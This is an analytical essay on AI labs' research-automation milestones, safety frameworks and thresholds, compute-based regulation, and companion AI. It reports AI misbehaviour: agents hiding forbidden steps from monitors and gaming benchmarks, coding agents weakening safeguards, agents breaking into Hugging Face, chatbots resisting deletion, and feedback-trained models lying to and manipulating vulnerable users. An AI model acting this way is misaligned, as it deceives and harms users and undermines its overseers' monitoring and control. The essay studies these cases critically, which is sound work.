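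Much of the post's evidence was about how heavily researchers used agents. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the research organisation ran 3.1 workdays of agent time for every human workday. One team had stopped holding office hours for colleagues with broken experiments because agents had become so good at fixing them. Success rates had risen since January, but more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. That is compatible with the definition, since interns need help too. High-level planning was still a minimal part of agents' output.

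Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result itself. The objection is fair, and the definition may also have been easier to meet than some people had expected. In March, *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* (2026) had described a system that would run experiments autonomously and make small discoveries. That description may have been the website's own rather than Altman's, but there would be no doubt if OpenAI had published a definition with a clear threshold for success when he announced the goal.

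In *Research acceleration*, a short note on OpenAI's post, Willison (2026) wrote of RSI, "I think it's their new AGI." The intern goal was at least more useful than AGI in that it had a deadline, so outsiders knew when to ask for the evidence.

### What agents completed by October

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) gave a clearer picture of how often agents succeed. In October, agents working without human intervention completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models. The weakness in serving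 code matters for automating AI research because more efficient serving would let a lab run more agents on the same chips.

For the September post, OpenAI produced these estimates with an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorted past sessions into successes and failures. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. It used an updated version of this method for the November comparison. Leaving out uncertain cases can make the reported success rate quite inaccurate. If 40 tasks in 100 clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

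OpenAI also cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. This could in principle account for the entire rise. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If a fifth of the tasks are easy, the overall success rate is 24%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and start giving them easy tasks half the time, the rate rises to 45% even if the agents haven't improved. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since other measures of ability rose steeply over the same months, but nobody can tell how much of the 23-point rise came from better models and how much from better delegation.

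Naam's comparison of these data with METR's time horizons implies that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person only about 12 minutes.

The researchers had mixed views of the agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that they criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". When OpenAI sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, the researchers credited them to people, but they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the first stage of training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last.

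### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* treats research automation as a trend for the public to watch, in case the world decides to slow AI development down. Amodei has called for companies to coordinate on the pace. Kahn (2026) noted in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules on the same weekend that OpenAI announced its intern. The two companies' leaders sound more alike on this subject than their companies' goals would suggest.

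Anthropic's index uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 research tasks in its internal records. Claude investigated how staff and AI carried them out, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task meant doing most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

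The 26% figure measures who leads the work, while OpenAI's 46% measures how often delegated tasks succeed, so the two numbers can't show which company is ahead. But they suggest that a lab can automate its research very quickly without organising around a public deadline like OpenAI's.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The assessment was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that METR saw no bottleneck that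 would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. He concedes that someone who looked only at publicly released models could argue that there was a single jump in capability rather than a faster trend.

Google DeepMind has presented its work in this area more broadly, introducing AlphaEvolve as a tool for finding many kinds of algorithms, including for mathematics and chip design. Improving Gemini was one of several uses. Google has since begun publishing data on how its staff use AI, which Naam welcomes as a step towards OpenAI's level of openness.

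### Sora and the steering question

If the goal of automating AI research steered OpenAI, its resources should have moved towards that goal and away from other work, and there is some evidence that they did. *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* cites an MIT Technology Review report that OpenAI had refocused its entire research operation around building an AI researcher. In 2026 the company also moved resources away from side projects, including its video generator, Sora. Brockman explained that Sora was a different branch of the technology.

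That explanation fits the milestone well, because almost any improvement in reasoning or programming helps an agent debug a training run, while better video generation helps little. The order of events also fits, since Altman had announced the research goals in October 2025.

But cost and competition would have pushed OpenAI the same way. Generating video takes a lot of computing power, which the company could use for products that earned more. Anthropic was competing hard for programmers and businesses, and the models that sell as coding agents are largely the same ones that automate research. A lab that cared only about revenue could therefore have dropped Sora to focus on coding agents and explained the decision exactly as Brockman did. Giving up a profitable video business would have been much better evidence that the goal of automating research steered OpenAI's decision.

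OpenAI's data show that computing power also moves easily for other reasons. In August, after early signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, the company confined the model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models in the analysed training work fell by 59.2%, and OpenAI found that increases for other models offset about 85% of the fall. So researchers would have found a use for Sora's chips whatever the reason for cutting it.

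OpenAI's staffing also shifted. EconoTimes reports that the work OpenAI classified as safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any research area the company tracked. OpenAI attributed this to new hires, transfers and the aftermath of a security incident in July. I think the research goal influenced what OpenAI cut, while commercial pressure was probably enough to make it cut something.

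### Alignment research with a score

OpenAI's main safety argument for the goal is that an automated AI researcher can also do alignment research. The best evidence for this comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten faults in small open models, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (caving in to a user's mistaken belief).

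For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and received a score from a separate evaluator. On each benchmark the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score)/(perfect score − original score)

A model that went from 40% to 85% honest answers would therefore score 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores over three to five benchmarks. This mean is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't score well by neglecting one. For example, scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0 average 0.53 but have a geometric mean of 0. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

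The best methods reduced all ten faults, and the improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the results did not generalise, as we would expect from Goodhart's law.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents for two reasons, both of which Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people had up to eight hours and no chance to test and revise their ideas, and each winning automated method was the best of roughly 150. Still, the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the people. Agents that started from a human idea also did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

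The agents cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 recorded runs. Some resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Others built training data to imitate the benchmark or hid a forbidden step from the monitor. The researchers excluded the runs in which they caught cheating.

### Alignment research without one

Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because benchmarks for them already existed. They contrast these faults with problems that have no reliable score, such as supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. An automated researcher has to rely on judgement for such problems.

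The Rundown AI reports that the researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticised their agents' judgement, although the agents' estimated success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled since March. The complaints were about AI research in general, so they are weaker evidence than a test of models on alignment problems would be.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how an AI with poor judgement could do harm even without wanting to sabotage anything. Automated researchers might produce a convincing case that the next model is safe, but with a systematic error that neither they nor the people checking could see. The lab would then go ahead with more confidence than before, which is worse than knowing it had no solution.

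The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The error was found quickly because a proof can be checked line by line, which isn't possible for an argument that a model will behave well in situations nobody has tested. AI agents may also interfere with the checks that do exist. In an incident report of 20 October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

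Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods that do well on them, and people refine the results. This would probably speed up work on faults that people already know how to measure. It would also make the supply of good benchmarks the new bottleneck, and METR found that models were still weak at designing them.

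## Milestones as triggers for safety commitments

OpenAI hopes to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That goal closely resembles "fully automated AI R&D," a capability covered by the company's own safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The policy requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model with that capability until it has specified suitable safeguards.

A safety commitment tied to a milestone has the form "when a model reaches ability X, we will do Y". It lets a company carry on for now and postpone the most burdensome measures until they are needed. Its value depends on who measures X, who can change the terms and how much of a burden Y is. Under its old contract with Microsoft, OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early. A safety threshold usually gives a company a reason to declare late, because once its model crosses the threshold, it may have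 to delay a product while rivals keep selling theirs.

### The Charter's promise to step aside

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if one came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with too little time for safety. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but wrote that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

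Small differences between forecasts can decide whether a rival project meets the OpenAI Charter's example trigger, a better-than-even chance of reaching AGI within two years. A 30% chance in each year gives a two-year chance of 1 − 0.7², or 51%, so OpenAI should stop competing and help. A 28% chance in each year gives 1 − 0.72², or about 48%, so OpenAI can keep competing. Nobody can forecast AGI to within two percentage points, even with an agreed definition. The Charter doesn't name an outside judge, so OpenAI would decide for itself whether its rival was safety-conscious enough to deserve help.

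The promise was easy to make in 2018, when OpenAI had no product to withdraw. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the promise and the cap on shareholders' returns as evidence that the company's structure gave it good incentives. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 ended the cap. By the summer of 2026, the company had taken $50 billion from Amazon alone, and its investors would presumably object to handing the lead to a competitor.

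The assistance promise then disappeared from the company's newer statement of values. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects that OpenAI will at times have to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This is broader than the Charter in one respect, since it could cover a joint pause among evenly matched rivals. But it has no trigger, and it doesn't commit OpenAI to stop competing with anyone. Altman also promised to be transparent about when, how and why the company's principles change, yet the post doesn't mention the old promise or explain its absence.

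OpenAI never announced that it had withdrawn the promise, so Euronews (2026) went slightly too far in taking the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, two months after Altman's post, with both the promise and the two-year trigger intact. However, there is no public sign that OpenAI has ever tested a rival against the trigger.

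The promise may also have expired, because it applies only if another project gets close to AGI before OpenAI does. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reported that OpenAI believed Astra probably marked the onset of AGI, and linked this to the Charter's definition. If that is right, no other project can now reach AGI before OpenAI. Any rival with a model nearly as strong as Astra would also probably have met the two-year trigger by 2025. OpenAI could then defend its decision to keep competing only by arguing that it was ahead or that its rivals weren't safety-conscious.

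### Thresholds for particular dangers

The Preparedness Framework sets out what OpenAI must do without using the term AGI. Its second version dates from April 2025, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. The framework tracks three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI includes a danger in this group only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with the tools of 2021, and immediate or impossible to reverse. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

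OpenAI sets two thresholds for each kind of ability. A model at the "High" level significantly increases an existing risk, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level could create a new kind of threat, so the safeguards must also be in place during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model.

OpenAI runs the automated tests itself, and for most of them it sets in advance a score that indicates a model may have crossed a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, which can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for deeper testing by experts. The scores inform this decision but don't determine it. The group then assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's senior leadership can reject. A committee of the board oversees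 the process.

One of Astra's biology tests shows how much depends on who interprets the scores. The warning level was 80%, and Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly. But Astra had refused many of them because of its safety training, and a refusal doesn't show that a model lacks the knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore counts refusals as correct, which raises the score to 90%. OpenAI chose the more cautious method here, but the framework's two-level structure would also have allowed a less cautious one.

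Thresholds for particular dangers can give earlier warning than a threshold for AGI because AI abilities develop unevenly. In September 2026 OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and below High for self-improvement. Astra scored under half on AutomationBench. A policy triggered only when AI outperformed people at most economically valuable work might have required nothing of OpenAI that summer, although Astra could already break into well-protected software. The Charter's two-year trigger could in theory have given even earlier warning, but it relies on a forecast that nobody can check at the time.

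However, a list of dangers can be incomplete. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it didn't fit the definition of severe harm. It also moved a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown to a lower tier for abilities that still need research. A model can also do damage before it reaches the top threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6, its newest model at the time, High for cybersecurity.

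Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that if the break-in didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much better "how this threshold works". Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) also gives a more lenient reading, in which a model might have to gain deep control of a computer's operating system to reach the threshold. The threshold allows both readings because it refers to "many" hardened systems and exploits "of all severity levels", and OpenAI has not given a number for "many".

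### When AI can do the research

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are the other two well-known policies of this kind. All three companies have set thresholds for AI that does AI research, but they measure that ability differently. The table uses OpenAI's policy from April 2025, Google DeepMind's from September 2025, and Anthropic's from May 2025, which Anthropic rewrote in February 2026.

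| | Lower threshold | What follows | Higher threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | As useful as giving every researcher a "mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 | Stronger security | A "superhuman research-scientist agent", or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Halt development until OpenAI has specified Critical-level safeguards |
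| Anthropic | Fully automates the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | Stronger security, and a written case that the risks from misaligned models are acceptable | Causes two years of progress in one year | Still stronger security, and a similar case |
| Google DeepMind | Has sped up AI progress substantially beyond its historical rate | Stronger security, and a safety review that also covers large internal uses | Fully automates any Google team that works on improving AI, at a similar cost | Still stronger security, and a similar review |

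The thresholds based on speed are the easiest to connect with data. Anthropic estimated that "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Two years of growth in a single year would be a roughly 1,000-fold increase (35 × 35). METR estimated in October 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the historical rate, which is close to double that rate, but METR measured benchmark scores, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

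OpenAI's version of the speed test would give a late warning. Its example of a fivefold acceleration is a generation of progress in four weeks, and a model crosses the threshold only if that pace lasts "for several months". If several means three, OpenAI would have built about three more generations of models before it could confirm that it should have stopped. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator in its framework. The leading indicator, the superhuman research scientist, could come sooner, but OpenAI hasn't defined "superhuman". *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that because AI already outperforms people at some narrow research tasks, OpenAI should explain what more it requires.

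The same critique notes that the system card for GPT-5.5, an earlier model, listed outside testers for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement. Astra's card has the same gap, since every test it reports under self-improvement is OpenAI's own. In one of them, Astra fixed 78% of 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days. That was below the warning level for High, but the card doesn't state what that level is. Three days after publishing the card, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern. The two claims are compatible because an intern is less useful than a mid-career engineer, but OpenAI made both judgements itself, and both were in its interest.

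In November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement, but not the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The rating added little to OpenAI's obligations. The only safeguard the 2025 framework requires at this level is High-standard security, which GPT-6.2 Astra already needed because of its biology rating. We have yet to see what OpenAI would do if a self-improvement rating required it to stop work on a model.

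### Astra crosses the Critical line

OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold did have a price. Besides exploiting unknown flaws unaided, a model can reach the Critical level by carrying out new kinds of attack from only a general instruction. OpenAI took several steps as the evidence about Astra came in:

- After the Hugging Face break-in in July, it paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks.
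- On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It paused internal work on the model that didn't yet meet stricter security rules.
- On 18 August its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold. It restarted a large run on 28 August.
- On 1 September it formally classed Astra as Critical.
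- On 3 September it released Astra to a limited set of organisations, and planned to give it to paying ChatGPT users and outside developers within days.

OpenAI limited Astra's strongest hacking abilities to its small group of testers for longer, and planned to follow this with a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, the ordinary version completed 2.4% of requests to write code proving that a flaw could be exploited, compared with 92% for the Daybreak Blue version.

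The safeguards also used computing power that OpenAI could have spent on research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the work.

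OpenAI had good evidence for the classification, though some of it was weaker than the scores imply. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but it may have memorised some of the flaws during training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used another that it recalled. The expert-led tests are more convincing because Astra had to find unknown flaws. Specialists gave it a goal and ordinary research tools, and intervened only for safety and to check its results. Within 29 hours, it broke out of a browser's protections. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the browser's usual defences, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

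Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could therefore have read "many hardened real-world critical systems" strictly and argued that Astra fell short. It chose the more cautious classification, Critical, which is evidence against the suspicion that a company will always place its model just below the threshold. But a Critical rating also advertises a model's power, and OpenAI announced this one two days before Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era".

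It is harder to judge whether OpenAI kept its promise. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI stopped the work that fell short of its new security rules and let other work on Astra continue. By the time it formally classed the model as Critical, it had decided that the safeguards were good enough for release, so the full halt never took effect. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached this level. On 18 August, eleven days after it could no longer rule out the Critical level, it still described the update as something it would do in the future.

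This flexibility was there from the start. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the 2025 version for rarely specifying how confident OpenAI must be that a safeguard works, and concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment". In August 2026 OpenAI wrote the stricter security rules, decided whether its own work met them and decided when to resume. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained.

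The threshold probably changed OpenAI's behavior. OpenAI tightened the rules for Astra within a day of concluding that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, and some of those rules applied only to Astra. But the threshold's effect is hard to separate from that of the break-in. The August account attributes the two-week training pause to both, while OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) links it to the break-in. Having just let its agents attack another business, OpenAI had plenty of reasons to improve its security even without a written policy.

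### Anthropic gives up pausing alone

Anthropic's 2023 policy went further than OpenAI's Charter in one way, by committing the company to pause unilaterally. If its models became too capable for its safeguards, Anthropic would stop training stronger ones until the safeguards were adequate. Version 3 of the policy dropped this commitment in February 2026.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. If a careful company stops and the others don't, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic also argued that its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Some of the strongest security measures in the old policy were probably beyond any single company without government help, and governments had been slower to act than Anthropic had hoped. The new version separates what Anthropic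 will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also commits the company to publish regular reports on its models' risks.

If a company is four months ahead of its nearest rival, pausing alone can delay the next, more dangerous level of AI by at most four months. If it has no lead, the direct delay is close to zero. A pause could still do some good by persuading other companies to stop or alarming a government into acting, but there is no precedent for judging how likely either is.

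On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The center accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cited the February decision as evidence. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

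The critics are right about the promise itself. Anthropic could have foreseen in 2023 the competitors it was worried about in 2026, and a commitment to pause is only useful if the company keeps it when pausing becomes difficult. Anyone who joined, funded or trusted the company because of that commitment has a reasonable complaint. But that doesn't mean Anthropic should have kept the policy, because keeping a mistaken promise can also be a bad idea. Amodei's call for companies to coordinate on the pace of development is consistent with the new position, but it makes any slowdown depend on people outside Anthropic.

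The other two companies had made similar exceptions. Google DeepMind says in its framework that its adoption of some measures may depend on whether other developers adopt them too. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but its conditions are stricter. It must confirm this rigorously, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly and remain more protective than the rival. The announcement requirement makes OpenAI's exception better, because outsiders would at least know when the company had used it.

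### Counting computing power instead

Lawmakers have mostly chosen triggers that are easier to measure than ability, such as the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must test the model, protect it against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ calculations, including those used in later rounds of training. Its strictest requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

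A developer can estimate training compute before it starts. A common rule of thumb is

training calculations ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ calculations, enough to cross the European line but not the Californian one. Nobody has to decide what "superhuman" means, and the company can't escape by arguing that its model performed badly on a test. The European rule even requires developers to notify the authorities within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the line, which may be long before anyone knows what the model can do.

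Compute is still only a proxy for danger, and a less reliable one as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that needed 1.2 × 10²⁵ calculations in one year would need only 0.3 × 10²⁵ two years later. The later model would be equally dangerous but fall well below the European line. The formula also leaves out improvements made after training. Astra's score on ARC Prize's games, for example, rose sharply with a different harness and no extra training. The trigger can also apply to models that pose little danger, since a company can use a great deal of computing power to train a mediocre model.

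A revenue threshold spares small companies expensive paperwork, but it measures a developer's sales rather than its models' capability. A laboratory that raised $5 billion from investors to build a superintelligence in secret, and sold nothing until it succeeded, would stay below California's revenue threshold and face only the lighter duties, even if its model were the most capable in the world. The threshold could also slightly encourage developers to keep powerful models for internal use.

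Both laws allow some correction of their triggers. The European Commission can change the compute threshold or designate a model that falls below it, using evidence such as the model's abilities and number of users. In California, a state department reviews the definitions every year and recommends changes to the legislature. The people who may redefine the triggers are therefore at least different from the people bound by them, which isn't true of any of the companies' own policies.

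The laws also rely on companies' own ability thresholds. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they identify dangerous abilities, and to comply with it. A company that ignored its own threshold could therefore be fined, but only up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company that the heavier duties cover. Companies may still rewrite their frameworks, so a change like Anthropic's remains legal if the company publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

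European requirements have also made OpenAI consider dangers that its own policy does not track. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the Californian law and the European code of practice, has risk tiers for "harmful manipulation" and "loss of control" as well as for weapons and hacking. Harmful manipulation overlaps with persuasion, which OpenAI had removed from its own policy a year earlier.

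## Companionship as the goal

No major AI lab has defined AGI as AI that makes a good companion, although Meta's "personal superintelligence" comes close. Many people already use AI for company. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that 33% had turned to AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Most used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, and far fewer used companion apps.

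A lab that made companionship its milestone would need a way to tell a good companion from a bad one. Each of the obvious measures can improve while the user does worse:

| Measure | How it could improve while the user does worse |
|---|---|
| Time spent | The user talks to the AI late into the night and stops seeing friends |
| Return visits | The user feels distressed without the AI and comes back for relief |
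| Stated satisfaction | The AI praises a plan that will cost the user a job |
| Reported loneliness | The AI dulls the loneliness that would have made the user call somebody |
| Wellbeing months later | The users who did worst stop answering the survey |

Users' wellbeing months later is the measure closest to what most people would want from a companion, but it is slow to collect and hard to trace to any one conversation. Missing answers can also distort it badly. If 100 users rate their wellbeing at 6 out of 10 on average, and the 20 unhappiest, who average 3, stop answering, the reported average rises to 6.75 even though nobody is happier.

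### A score that the AI can change

A person who talks to the same AI companion every day for a year may come to judge it by different standards, whereas a program that tests code applies the same standard to every submission. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that alignment research usually treats people's goals as fixed before they start using the AI. In a long relationship, the AI influences both what its user wants and how the user judges its behaviour. They call for "socioaffective alignment", which means aligning an AI with human goals while accounting for how the AI and its user influence each other.

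A user's rating can be written as R(a, u), where a is the AI's answer and u is the user's state, including what the user believes, wants and expects. The AI can raise R by giving better answers. Over many conversations, it can also raise R by changing u so that the user gives high ratings to answers the AI can easily produce.

A user might at first rate frank advice 6 out of 10 and flattery 7, but after a month of flattery rate frank advice 4 and flattery 8. A lab that collected ratings at the end of the month would find flattery ahead by four points, three of them only because the flattery changed the user. Asking the user which style is better wouldn't settle the matter, because the flattery changed the judgement they would use to answer.

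Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues call it "social reward hacking" when an AI uses social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in ways that bring short-term reward, such as longer conversations or better ratings, but harm the user's long-term wellbeing. This can happen without the AI or its developer intending it. Examples include flattery and attempts by chatbots on the companion app Replika to talk users out of deleting it. Such attempts conflict with corrigibility, the principle that people should be able to change an AI or shut it down without resistance. Attachment can also make an AI harder to change or shut down, even if the AI doesn't try to persuade anyone, since users have grieved when companies closed or altered their companions.

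But friends and teachers also change what people want, and we usually don't call that manipulation. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues describe three dilemmas without claiming to solve them. A companion must weigh what its user wants now against what will benefit the user later, influence the user without taking over the user's choices, and offer company without replacing other people. They suggest helping users notice patterns in the relationship that the users would reject on reflection. That is a sensible test, but months with the AI may already have changed how a user judges the relationship. A developer could instead record the user's aims at the start and judge the companion against those, though this would count every genuine change of mind as a failure.

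### Training on a thumbs-up

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when developers train a model directly on its users' approval. The researchers started with a small open model from Meta that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model towards the conversations the users liked and away from those they disliked, then repeated the process with the new model.

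They used four settings, and the model learned to behave badly in all of them within a few rounds:

- In conversations resembling therapy, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, steal or become violent.
- When a booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded, or tried to put them off the trip.
- When users were unsure about something harmful, such as trying smoking, it left out the drawbacks.
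- On politics, it strongly agreed with users' views, however extreme.

All the simulated users in these runs rewarded such behaviour, which is unrealistic, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users open to manipulation. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, but gave everyone else appropriate advice.

We should expect a model that maximises average approval to treat vulnerable users differently. Suppose 98% of users approve of honest advice 80% of the time, while the other 2%, who are vulnerable, approve of it 20% of the time but approve of encouragement 90% of the time. Giving everyone honest advice results in an average approval of 78.8%. Giving the vulnerable users encouragement instead raises the average to 80.2%, which a product team would see as a small, welcome improvement.

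The obvious remedies worked poorly. Even when ordinary safety examples made up three quarters of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, though they improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more. But in the booking setting, the model then lied less and more often discouraged users from booking, which is harder to detect.

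The main limitation is that Williams and colleagues used simulated users and chose settings where they expected trouble. Later research shows that real people also reward flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In a further experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or a more balanced one. Those who talked to the flattering model felt more strongly that they had been right, were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship, and rated the model's answers 9% higher in quality. These experiments support the idea that approval can reward harmful advice, but they don't test whether a deployed model learns to single out vulnerable users.

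### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company used several reward signals in reinforcement learning, including signals for correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, which had each looked beneficial individually, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

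Adding a modest weight for user ratings to a model's reward can reverse its behaviour, as an invented example shows. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main reward signal and 0.5 on users' thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs make up 20% of the total reward, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. Once thumbs rise above a third of the total, training pushes the model towards flattery, even if most of the reward still favours frankness.

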